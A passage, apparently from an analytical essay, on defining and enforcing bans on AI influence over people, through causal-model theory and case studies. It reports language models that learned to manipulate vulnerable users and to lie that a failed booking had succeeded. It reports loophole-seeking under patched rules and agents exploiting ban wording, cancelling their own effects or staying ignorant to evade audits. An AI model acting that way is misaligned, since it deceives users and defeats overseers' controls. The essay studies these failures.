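Suppose the agent handles goals with up to 101 sub-goals and δ is 0.1. The error is at most 0.075 for a transition with probability 0.5 and at most 0.015 for one with probability 0.01, so the agent's model could give the rarer transition a probability of zero. The formula guarantees an error below 0.001 for that transition only if the agent handles goals with more than about 22,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn rare transitions. Many effects on people are this small. The Facebook messages, for example, raised turnout among their recipients by 0.24 percentage points.

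These are worst-case limits, and real agents may do better. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's condition, but the average error in their implied models still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The theorem does not apply to myopic agents, which pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of an optimal myopic agent implies nothing about the transition probabilities. Roughly, the agent needs to know only which action is better, not how likely either is to succeed. This exception matters because designers sometimes make systems myopic for safety, and a recommender that maximises the next click is already close to myopic.

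Three further limits affect a ban on influence:

- The agent sees the whole state, whereas people's preferences are largely hidden. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible.
- An agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. It might not know whether a user's opinions drive her clicks or her clicks drive her opinions, and the ban on using opinions as a means depends on that.
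- The agent may not use the model that its policy implies, so a rule that it applies by consulting its predictions could miss an effect that is only implicit in its habits.

The theorems therefore support the objection for an agent with varied, long-range goals that depend on what people think and do, because such an agent needs a good model of the larger effects of its actions on people. But a ban can still fail if its wording does not cover what the agent knows, if training selects a route that the agent does not predict, or if the agent does better under the ban with a poor model.

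### When the ban uses an older model's variables

Designers write a ban using the variables they have at the time, so if the agent later discovers new options, its model may contain a route that the ban's wording does not cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why an agent would tend to find such routes. Suppose an AI system maximises a utility function U₁, and its best plan, X₁, turns out to be harmful. The programmers add a penalty P₁ that excludes X₁, giving U₂ = U₁ + P₁. But whatever made X₁ score well is still in U₂, so the new best plan is likely to be the plan most similar to X₁ that avoids the penalty.

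Arbital's example is an AI system meant to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving them heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. It moves on to cocaine, then to inventing a drug they have not penalized. When they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it plans to build a machine that will do so, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign. After each patch, it behaves well until it becomes capable enough to think of the next option.

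According to Arbital, this pattern occurs only when the system searches for anything that achieves its goal, the options are too numerous and complicated for the programmers to describe everything near the forbidden one, and the programmers can't define exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a ban on the centre square works because anyone can check that no other square has the same effect.

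Something similar happened to Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. Eurisko used warships as fuel tenders, which stay behind the front line, so that damaged ships could swap places with fresh ones. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to make swapping slower. Lenat reported that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not slow the fleet.

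The bus town's rule against messages to voters failed in the same way. New routes are mainly a problem for rules like this one, which list forbidden methods. A rule that forbids any effect on the vote also covers timetables, fares and anything else the agent later models as affecting the vote.

Even a rule that names what it protects can become outdated if the agent learns to divide the protected variable more finely. Suppose the rule protects residents' support for the mandate, as measured by a poll. Of every 100 residents, 45 are in favour and 55 against, and everyone votes. The digital mind learns that support and turnout respond to different things, and finds a timetable that keeps 30 per cent of opponents from voting. The yes-share becomes

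45 / (45 + 0.7 × 55) ≈ 0.54

The poll still shows 45 per cent support. The digital mind predicts every step of this, but the rule has no variable for turnout.

The agent could learn the purpose of a patch instead of its wording, but this assumes that the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the patches. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and gets another patch. After a few patches, it could infer that it should not break vases at all, since that rule is simpler than a list of colours. Image classifiers generalise from examples in a comparable way. But "avoid what the auditors notice" fits a list of patches against influence at least as well as "don't influence voters".

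A more capable agent is at least better able to understand what a general rule means. A comment on Arbital's page adds that sensible designers are unlikely to build a system that maximises an explicit objective minus a few ad hoc penalties, because the approach is clearly hopeless. The reply on the page is that other designs may also end up searching a rich set of options. Arbital recommends listing what the system may do instead of what it may not do.

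Designers can also look for the next loophole themselves. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search for errors in a learned reward. When the search finds a flaw, it examines similar states more closely, and it gradually moves away from areas it has already covered. This suits loopholes that resemble the original flaw. But a bus timetable does not look much like a campaign message, so a search that started from campaign messages would find the timetable loophole only if its measure of similarity reflected effects on the vote.

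### Routes that training finds

An agent can also come to use a route without predicting it if the process that produced the agent rewarded the results. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs, as when a recommender changes who uses it or what its users like. Krueger et al. call an incentive to cause such changes hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training.

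One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. It earns these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent 0.5 more on the current step, whatever it did on the last one. But cooperating raises the reward on the next step, so an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. Cooperation therefore represents changing one's future environment. Krueger and colleagues trained agents to maximise only the present reward, so the agents should defect.

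Ordinary learning produced agents that defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. With this addition, the agents often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. An agent that happened to cooperate was usually in a better situation, so it scored well and was copied.

The agent's policy was a single number, its probability of defecting, so it had no model of the next step and could not have held one. If an auditor had interpreted a ban on influencing the future using this agent's own causal model, the ban would have prohibited nothing, even though training had selected the agent for that influence.

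This can also happen without selection between agents. Krueger and colleagues tested a single Q-learner that counted only the present reward. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of each move came from steps that followed the same move. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection. In three of five runs, the learner went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

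As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefited from each cooperative move. This reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels in most cases. It did not work well in their simulated recommender, which Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives. There, population-based training made the networks more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further.

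Selection can also produce systems that use physical routes no designer had in mind. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. They varied the connections between transistors at random and kept the circuits with the best output. Some of the winners did not oscillate at all. Instead, they picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial. These circuits used radio waves without having any beliefs about them, and the experimenters had not thought to include radio waves in the experiment.

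### Language models trained on user feedback

Language models also learn from human approval, and some people approve of things that harm them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In each round, a model talked to the users, received the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and learned to produce more of what they liked. It found new behaviour only through random variation in its answers.

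In one setting, the model acted as a therapist, and only 2 per cent of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from details about them and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change.

It is hard to tell whether such a model represents its influence. It treats vulnerable users differently, so something in the network must track which users are vulnerable. But when Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it sometimes described manipulating the user for that purpose. Williams and colleagues hesitate to infer an intention to manipulate, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.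 An auditor who relied on the stated reasons could conclude that most of the harmful advice was an attempt to help.

Another experiment combines this problem with the nearest unblocked strategy. The model was supposed to book travel, but the booking tool failed. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Nobody needed to plan this for training to produce a new way to avoid bad ratings after the filter blocked the first.

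The users in these experiments were simulated. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which also trained language models on simulated audiences, points out that real people can check facts elsewhere and punish fabrications. Less detailed evidence from deployed systems suggests something similar. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

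Developers of other systems disagree about how far to trust such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found that users of its chat models often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so it did not train directly on predicted ratings. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a deployed video recommender, argues instead that real feedback reduces the risk of a system exploiting errors in a learned reward. In its live tests, training on user feedback raised watch time by 0.61 per cent, against 0.54 per cent for a learned reward model. But watch time would also rise if the recommender had changed its users' tastes, so this result can't rule out influence.

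Some routes run through a whole market of AI systems. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, in which people choose a model that suits their politics, the model learns from its audience's feedback, and the models drift apart. To test the second step, they trained pairs of identical models on synthetic feedback, one from an audience of 90 per cent Democrats and the other from an audience of 90 per cent Republicans. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two models in a pair gave different answers 12 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the type of model.

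Törnberg and colleagues then simulated the whole loop and found that the models attracted increasingly different audiences. No model in this loop needs a variable for who its users are or what its competitors do. The evidence for the full loop is weak, because the audiences were deliberately extreme and only the simulation connects the steps. In a small separate experiment, mixing feedback from the whole population into both models' training reduced disagreement from 32 per cent to 4 per cent. A developer can therefore weaken such a route even if the model does not represent it.

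### Whether ignorance pays

In one version of the bus town, the new timetable saves 0.5 points and the digital mind values the yes-share at 10 points per unit. With the full model and a strict ban on influencing the vote, it keeps the old timetable and earns 4.5 points. With the no-market model, it adopts the new one and earns 10 × 0.55 + 0.5 = 6.0 points. A developer who tested both models and kept the one with better results would choose the no-market model.

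This is selection again, and the digital mind itself has no motive to stay ignorant. An agent can deliberately avoid learning about a route only if it suspects that the route exists. Suppose the digital mind thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the new timetable raises the yes-share by 0.10, and that otherwise it has no effect. A free study would settle the question. For simplicity, suppose also that the digital mind now cares only about the 0.5 points it would save.

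If the rule forbids expected effects above 0.05, the new timetable is allowed without the study, because its expected effect is 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03. After the study, it is allowed only if there turns out to be no effect. The expected savings are

without the study: 0.5

with the study: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

The digital mind therefore loses 0.15 points on average by finding out. Information normally can't hurt a decision-maker, who can ignore it, but this rule doesn't let the digital mind ignore what it learns.

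If the rule instead forbids any action that might affect the vote, the digital mind may not use the new timetable until it has shown that the timetable doesn't affect the vote. It saves nothing without the study and 0.35 points on average with it, so it has an incentive to run the study. The incentive for ignorance therefore depends on how the rule treats uncertainty. But this second rule is at least as restrictive as the strict ban.

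*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how agents remain wrong about the world. An agent chooses the best-fitting model from a fixed set, using data that its own actions produce. If the truth is outside the set, the agent settles on the nearest model inside it. In the bus town, a digital mind that can represent effects on the vote only up to 0.02 would settle on 0.02 however many elections it observed, even if the true effect was 0.10. It would therefore always comply with a rule whose threshold was 0.05.

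An agent can also avoid the evidence that would correct its beliefs. In another of their examples, an agent either flatters users or tells them the truth, and assumes that flattery's chance of winning approval and honesty's chance sum to 1. Suppose flattery actually wins approval 60 per cent of the time and honesty 80 per cent. An agent that always flatters sees 60 per cent approval and infers that honesty would win only 40 per cent, so it never tries honesty.

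Xu and colleagues therefore explain how ignorance persists, but not why an agent would want it. Their agent doesn't choose its set of models, and its mistake loses it approval. In the bus town, by contrast, the digital mind benefits from ignorance because the ban applies only to effects it knows about.

Xu and colleagues' experiment on deception has a further weakness. Language models chose between an honest action worth 10 points and a deceptive one worth 100 if it succeeded and −100 if the model got caught, so deception had the higher expected score only if the risk of getting caught was below 45 per cent. The researchers used the system prompt, the developer's instructions to the model, to make some models overconfident. These models kept deceiving nearly every time, even as the true risk approached 100 per cent. They may have been unable to learn the true risk, as the theory requires,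 but they may also have simply followed the prompt, since a prompt does not remove a belief from the set of beliefs a model can form.

Xu and colleagues suggest designing AI systems that can't represent the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. How well this supports a ban on influence depends largely on which beliefs the designers remove. A system will be cautious if it can't believe its influence is zero. But if it can't believe it has any influence, every policy complies with the ban, which is also the drawback of the deliberately false models.

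An agent's model can omit a route even if the agent has no incentive to omit it. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender with a model that predicts how a user will react to an item, given her history. The paper explicitly leaves out what other content becomes available and how the platform distributes attention. The model could learn some effects on the same user, because her history includes past recommendations, but it could not learn that the recommender changes what creators produce and therefore what she sees next year. The narrower model is easier to build, and a ban defined in terms of it would give developers another reason not to extend it.

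### An agent in a sealed room

Sometimes designers want the agent to have the narrower model. In 2020, Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proposed an agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door, and the agent cares only about rewards in the current episode. Nothing it causes outside the room can change those rewards, so it seems to have no motive to gain power there.

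But the agent's motives depend on its own model of where rewards come from. A model in which rewards depend on events outside the room might predict all past rewards correctly. An agent that adopted this model would have a reason to influence the outside world, even though the real room gave it no such reason.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter dealt with this by making the agent favour models that need less memory to simulate an episode. They assumed that, among sufficiently accurate models, those that make rewards depend on the agent's effects on the outside world need more memory than a harmless one, because they must simulate more of the world. They also assumed that the true environment is among the models the agent considers. They proved, under these and some technical assumptions, that the agent very probably settles on a harmless model if its preference for low memory is strong enough.

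A harmless model removes the agent's motive to influence people outside the room, but the agent can still influence them through what it tells the operator, who later leaves. If the agent's model includes no effects outside the room, a ban on influencing people there rules out no actions in that model. The agent can also gain by influencing the operator while he is in the room, even if its model is exactly right.

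### What greater capability changes

Greater capability strengthens a ban most when the agent plans its influence and the ban describes the protected variable in general terms. As the agent's causal model improves, such a ban covers more routes, including some its designers never thought of. A capable agent is also better at working out that a rule about votes applies to turnout, if it is trying to follow the rule's purpose. If it is only trying to comply with the wording, the same ability helps it find loopholes, and a list of forbidden methods becomes outdated faster.

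The influence an agent learns through training probably gets worse as the agent becomes more capable. In the simulated recommender, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did only when the networks were more than 60 per cent accurate. With less accurate networks, it changed users less. Williams and colleagues also found harmful behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and they expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. They could not show this for longer conversations, because training over up to 10 steps was too unstable.

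Pressure to perform well pushes an agent to learn about routes that matter to its own goals, because missing them makes it perform worse. Missing a side effect doesn't hurt its performance, and may even help if the ban is interpreted using the agent's own causal model, since the ban then doesn't cover effects the model leaves out. A more capable agent is also better at predicting which questions have answers that would restrict it, so it could avoid investigating them.

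## Definitions that aim to need no chosen model

If an agent can gain from knowing little about its own influence, a ban should not depend on what the agent knows. The ban could instead treat influence as a fact about the world that any correct causal model would represent. An agent that influenced someone through a route missing from its model could then break the ban without knowing it, as a driver can speed while mistaken about the limit.

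Philosophers disagree about whether causation works like this. Their disagreement matters here because a ban on influence depends on whatever its notion of cause depends on.

### Causes relative to a set of variables

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward defines causation through interventions. He calls X a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables V, if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probabilities while further interventions hold every other variable in V fixed. X is a contributing cause of Y, relative to V, if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and some intervention on X would change Y while the variables off that chain stay fixed.

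Neither definition refers to anyone's beliefs. People choose which variables go into V, but whether one of those variables affects another is a fact about the world. In the bus town, changing the timetable raises the yes-share from 0.45 to 0.55, so the timetable is a cause of the vote relative to a V that contains only those two variables. The digital mind's no-market model contains both variables but no arrow between them, so it is incorrect.

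The choice of V can still change the answer when the effects of two routes cancel out. Suppose the new timetable also makes the buses late, and the annoyance lowers the yes-share by 0.10. The yes-share is then 0.45 under either timetable, so the timetable is not a cause of the vote relative to the same V. If we add the meetings with opponents to V and hold each resident's meetings fixed, the new timetable lowers the yes-share by 0.10, so it is a cause relative to this larger V.

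The philosopher Michael Strevens objected in 2007 that Woodward's definition makes causation depend on the perspective of whoever picks the variables. Woodward replied in 2008 that the definition describes when a set of variables correctly represents X as a contributing cause. X is a contributing cause without qualification if at least one such set exists, whether or not anybody has thought of it. *Interventionism Defended* (McCain 2015) explains that this reply works only if adding variables can never turn a cause back into a non-cause.

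Strevens thinks that adding a variable to a model can change whether something counts as a cause. In his example, a careless experimenter gets people to drink more bottled water by feeding them salty food, which also raises their risk of heart disease. If the only variables are bottled water and heart disease, the salty food appears to be a proper intervention on water, and water appears to cause heart disease. If the experimenter adds a variable for hardened arteries, the model shows that salt affects the heart by a route that doesn't involve water, so the salty food no longer counts as an intervention on water and water no longer counts as a cause of heart disease.

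McCain rejects this argument. Under Woodward's conditions, an intervention on water must not affect heart disease by a route that bypasses the water. Salt affects heart disease by such a route whether or not the model includes a variable for arteries. Adding that variable shows that the experiment was flawed, but it doesn't change what causes heart disease.

A ban that used Woodward's 2008 definition would cover every route, including those nobody has modelled. It would also be stricter than a ban on total effects, since it would forbid the timetable whose two effects cancel out. But compliance would be hard to prove. Gallow (2018) makes a similar point about the causes of single events in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*. If one correct model is enough to establish causation, then ruling it out means checking all the correct models. An auditor could prove a violation by finding one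 suitable set of variables, but the agent could never finish showing that no such set exists.

Woodward kept his definition of a direct cause relative to a set of variables V. He probably had to, since adding a mediator to V can turn a direct cause into an indirect one. Requiring the finest possible level of detail might leave no direct causes at all, because a continuous process always has room for another step. A ban on "direct influence" therefore means nothing until someone lists the variables, and an agent that writes the list can comply by adding a mediator to it.

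### The case for choosing the variables

There is also an argument for keeping all causal claims relative to a named set of variables. Suppose causal knowledge is meant to help people work out what they can change and how. An inspector who learns only that the timetable causes the vote "relative to some set of variables" can't do much with this until she knows that she has to hold the meetings fixed. If the claim names the variables, she knows which experiment to run.

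Interventions also have to come from outside the system they change. A town council can intervene on the timetable in a model that doesn't include the council. If a model included everything in the universe, nothing would be left outside it to intervene. On this view, every causal claim is about a part of the world that somebody has marked off. The boundary is a choice, but once it is set, the causal relations inside it are objective.

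A ban written on this basis would list its variables, and someone other than the agent would write the list, so the agent's beliefs would not affect whether an action broke the ban. But the ban could miss effects that cancel each other out along causal paths with no listed variable.

Exact cancellation is unlikely to happen by chance, but systems that keep something constant produce it all the time. Exercise heats the body directly and also triggers sweating, which cools it, so a person's temperature may hardly change. An agent that loses points for moving the yes-share has a reason to cancel its own effects in the same way. It could keep residents away from the opponents and offset the effect by running the buses late. The total effect on the yes-share would be zero, even though residents would have heard less from the opponents.

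### Verdicts that survive simplification

When someone asks what caused one particular vote, adding variables to the model can also flip the answer back and forth, as in Halpern's example. Gallow proposes a theory that removes some of this instability. Under this theory, removing an inessential variable from a correct model doesn't change whether one event qualifies as a cause of another.

"Inessential" has an exact meaning here. To remove a variable that factors outside the model determine, the modeller replaces it with its actual value. The variable is inessential if every remaining equation can still produce every value of the variable it governs. Suppose a resident votes no exactly when she goes to the market and the opponents' stall is there:

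votes no = goes to market AND stall is there

If the stall is there, the modeller can treat its presence as fixed and write "votes no = goes to market". If rain has kept the stall away, treating its absence as fixed gives an equation in which she never votes no. That equation wrongly implies that her vote could never depend on going to the market, so the stall is an essential variable on a rainy day.

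A variable that the model's equations determine is inessential if it is just a link in a chain. It must have one cause and at most one effect. No arrow may lead directly from that cause to that effect, and the equations that remain after removing the variable must pass the same test. If the resident goes to the market whenever the bus runs, the modeller can remove her trip and connect the bus directly to her vote.

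According to Gallow, the verdicts of earlier theories of single-event causation based on causal models, including Halpern and Pearl's, can change when a modeller makes such removals. If a ban used Gallow's theory instead, adding one more step to the model between the bus and the vote could not change whether an agent had broken the ban. A later theory in Gallow (2023), *How to Trace a Causal Process*, has the related property that adding variables to a model never overturns the model's causal claims.

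Both properties matter only to someone who already has a correct model. Gallow does not permit deleting the market along with its arrows, so his theory does not protect an auditor who starts from the model that omits the market.

His 2018 theory also needs information that the equations do not contain. Suppose a proposal to cut corporate taxes needs one more vote. Sammy votes for it, and Tammy would have done so if he hadn't. Sammy's vote caused the proposal to pass. In another story, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and jumps out of the way. The boulder's fall did not cause the hiker to survive, since it created the danger as well as the warning. Yet a modeller can represent both stories with equations of the same form.

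Gallow separates such cases by marking each value of a variable as either default or deviant. In the simple neuron networks he analyses, staying dormant is the default and firing is deviant. One event produces another if an unbroken chain of deviant states links them. Gallow then defines causation by weakening this relation just enough that removing inessential variables does not change which events count as causes.

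He acknowledges that such a theory is incomplete until something independent determines which values are defaults. The defaults are easy to determine for his neurons but hard to determine for a bus service. The new timetable works through things that do not happen, since a bus does not run and a resident does not meet the opponents. Cancelling the bus is a departure from the default if the default is a market with a bus, but it looks more like leaving things alone if the default is no bus. An agent that could set the defaults would therefore partly decide whether withdrawing a service counts as doing anything.

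### Background possibilities

Whether a model is correct may depend on a further choice. McDonald's *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* illustrates this with Alice, a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. Alice sees a scarlet chip and pecks at it. McDonald asks whether she pecked because the chip was red.

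If we hold the factory's production fixed, any red chip in the yard would be scarlet, so Alice would peck at a red chip and ignore any other chip. The model with an arrow from "red" to "pecks" is then accurate. But if the chip could have been any colour, it could have been another shade of red, which Alice would have ignored. The same model is then inaccurate, although the variables and the situation are the same.

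In another of McDonald's examples, the Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead and the plant dies. Suppose the greenhouse is open only from 12:00 to 12:20, and the biscuits are out only during that time, in a room that the fastest runner would need 20 minutes to reach from the greenhouse. If we hold all this fixed, eating the biscuits ruled out watering the plant, so it caused the plant's death. If he could have done both, eating the biscuits did not cause the death.

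In *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, McDonald concludes that one event causes another only relative to a set of background possibilities, called a modal profile. Given a modal profile, what causes what is not up to us. But several modal profiles are available, and no causal structure is uniquely correct. McDonald argues that this view is unavoidable for anyone who analyses single-event causation with causal models and takes causation to be independent of minds and language.

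If McDonald is right, a ban on influence has to state which alternatives were possible. Suppose the bus town has ten buses, and the digital mind moves two of them from the market route to the hospital route. If the number of buses is fixed, running more buses to the hospital caused residents to miss the opponents, much as eating biscuits killed the plant. If the town could have hired more buses, only the cut to the market route caused residents to miss them.

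An agent could exploit this by treating as fixed whatever leaves it no alternative. Suppose it treats its budget, its buses and its drivers' hours as fixed, and only the new timetable fits all of them. The new timetable then counts as causing nothing, because there is no other timetable to compare it with. To prevent this, the people who write the ban have to list the alternatives open to the agent as well as the variables.

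None of these theories lets an agent escape a ban through ignorance. They leave open some choices of variables, defaults and background possibilities, but auditors can make them without consulting the agent. A ban on total effects leaves the fewest choices, because adding detail to a correct model doesn't change a total effect. Auditors still have to specify the action, the baseline, the protected variable and the background possibilities.

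### If every physical difference counts

A ban that counts any difference in a person's physical state as influence seems to require no choice of variables.

But such differences are everywhere. A bus that leaves a minute late changes who stands next to whom at the stop and what they see. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), an online essay about the separation between people and their surroundings, gives subtler examples. Viruses in the air can affect a person in ways she can't control, and her brain waves spread into the fields around her.

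These differences also spread. Suppose each person whose day changes then changes the next day of ten others, however slightly. If those ten were always new people, the number affected on the tenth day would be

10¹⁰ = 10 billion

which is more than everyone alive. People's contacts overlap, so the real spread would be slower. Over several years, though, it would be surprising if anybody remained unaffected.

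A strict ban would then allow the agent to do only what the baseline specifies, down to the second. Without an agreed baseline, the ban would forbid everything, including shutting the agent down, since people would notice that the buses had stopped.

Most of these differences are haphazard. Suppose a one-minute delay makes 1 resident in 1,000 vote yes instead of no, and another 1 in 1,000 vote no instead of yes. The yes-share stays the same, and nobody could have predicted whose votes would change. A ban could exclude such effects by covering only predictable ones, but it would have to specify who is doing the predicting, because an effect that is haphazard to the council may be predictable to an agent that knows far more about the residents. The definition would therefore still depend on whose model is used.

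A ban that counted physical differences as influence would need a threshold in some unit. Percentage points suit votes but not beliefs or physical states in general. Bits of information can be used for anything that can vary.

### A boundary around a person

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, uses information to define the boundary of a living system, such as a cell, a person or humanity as a whole. The definition starts from the complete state of the world at each moment, W, which is meant to include every detail. W is not anyone's simplified model. For a given person, it has four parts:

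- V, the viscera, is her interior, including her thoughts.
- A, the active boundary, consists of features that her interior mainly controls, such as her speech and movements.
- P, the passive boundary, consists of features that the environment mainly controls, such as the state of her eyes and ears.
- E is the environment, meaning everything else.

The four parts together determine W, and W determines each of them, so the division leaves nothing out and counts nothing twice.

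With a perfect boundary, the environment reaches a person's interior only through her passive boundary. Light strikes her eyes, for example, and her eyes send signals to her brain. Infiltration measures how far reality departs from this:

Infil(φ) = Agg over t of I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Here φ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world, and t counts time steps. I is the conditional mutual information. To understand it, imagine an observer who knows the person's present interior, actions and perceptions and wants to predict her interior and actions one step later. I is the amount by which learning the state of the environment would reduce the observer's uncertainty. In general,

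I(X ; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

where H is uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit.

Suppose a screen shows a woman one of two pictures, chosen at random. The picture changes the state of her eyes before it changes her thoughts. An observer who knows the state of her eyes learns nothing more about her next thought by looking at the screen, so infiltration is zero. Now suppose an electrode puts one of two equally likely thoughts directly into her brain. The observer can't predict the thought from her perceptions but can predict it from the state of the electrode, so infiltration at that step is 1 bit.

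Agg combines the time steps into one number. Critch leaves open whether it is an average, a discounted average or a maximum, but the choice makes a large difference. If the electrode fires once in a million steps, average infiltration is 0.000001 bits and maximum infiltration is 1 bit. Under a ban based on the average, a single act of mind control in a long life would barely count.

Exfiltration is the matching quantity for the opposite direction. It measures how much information the interior gives about the next state of the environment and the passive boundary, beyond what the other three parts already give. Mind-reading is an example.

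Critch describes a person as following a decision rule, which gives the probabilities of her next interior state and actions from her present interior, actions and perceptions. The rule can describe her perfectly only if infiltration is zero. But a decision rule can also lead a living system to open its boundary, and then the crossing is not a violation. In Critch's example, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, exchange DNA. Alex does not violate Bailey's boundary if Bailey's own decision rule led it to open up. A patient who agrees to surgery is in a similar position to Bailey.

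The formula does not include the agent's model, so an agent that had no idea what its electrode did would infiltrate just as much as one that knew. Critch speculates that parties with very different preferences could agree to respect boundaries, because the definition uses only information and causation.

Every real boundary leaks a little information, so Critch asks only for approximate separation. A ban using this definition would still need a threshold for how many bits may leak.

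### Why bits do not measure importance

The number of bits that an action transmits is a poor guide to how much it matters. In the bus town, suppose both timetables are equally likely. An observer who doesn't know which one is running gives each resident a 0.50 chance of voting yes. Learning the timetable changes this to 0.45 or 0.55. Writing H(p) for the uncertainty about a vote with probability p of being yes, the mutual information between the timetable and one resident's vote is

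H(0.50) − H(0.45) ≈ 1 − 0.993 ≈ 0.007 bits

because H(0.45) and H(0.55) are equal. This tiny amount of information goes with a reversed majority.

If the timetable also determines which of two stops a resident waits at, it carries 1 bit of information about her location, roughly 140 times as much as it carries about her vote. A limit of 0.01 bits per resident would forbid the digital mind from moving a bus stop but allow it to decide the vote.

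Adding up the bits over all residents does not help, because the choice between two timetables can never carry more than 1 bit, however many people it affects. If 10,000 residents vote independently, the auditors can almost always tell from the winning side which timetable was running, so the timetable carries nearly 1 bit about the winner. The auditors would therefore find the same influence negligible if they chose a single vote as their variable, but nearly as large as possible if they chose the result.

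### Which histories the measure assumes

The figure of 0.007 bits also assumes that each timetable is equally likely. If the digital mind ran the new timetable in 1 per cent of histories, the figure would be about 0.0003 bits. If it ran the new timetable in every history, the figure would be zero, because the observer would have nothing to learn. An agent that always steers the vote therefore gets the best possible score on this kind of measure.

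Infiltration has the same weakness, since it depends on φ. If an electrode puts the same thought into a woman's head at the same moment in every history, an observer learns nothing new from the electrode's state, so the electrode adds nothing to infiltration.

One reply is that φ should be the true distribution, which the world determines, but it is hard to say what that distribution is. A simulated world might contain only one pattern drifting through empty space. Many boundaries in this world have low infiltration because nothing happens that would test them. If the world also contains projectiles that the pattern has to dodge, fewer boundaries have low infiltration. The result therefore depends on whether somebody includes the projectiles.

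A better reply is to include in φ every history that the world's stable mechanisms could produce. If the town has an operator that can change the timetable, φ should contain histories with each timetable. But someone has to supply a description of those mechanisms, and that description is a causal model.

Auditors can also drop φ and compare interventions. The vote under do(D = 1) differs from the vote under do(D = 0) by 0.10, however often the digital mind chooses each. This fixes the case of the agent that always steers the vote, but auditors must again decide which alternatives were open, which was McDonald's point.

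### Whether the boundary belongs to the world or the model

Critch's boundary is a version of a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. An observer who knows the values of these variables can learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are tools for reasoning with a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries between an organism and its environment. The latter are named after the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

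Bruineberg and colleagues argue that researchers have persistently confused blankets in a model with boundaries in the world. Finding a blanket does not show that a boundary exists without additional philosophical premises, which don't follow from the success of the mathematics. So if auditors checking a ban on influence find a blanket around a person in their reference model, they may have learned only about the model.

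Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that the distinction is useful but too sharp. A researcher can start with a blanket as a statistical tool and gradually add the mechanisms that maintain the real boundary, such as the processes by which an organism produces and renews itself, so that the model supports increasingly realistic claims. But Seth and colleagues also insist that even a very detailed model is still a model. Their reply gives auditors a reason to trust a well-tested model of a person's boundary, but auditors would still need such a model.

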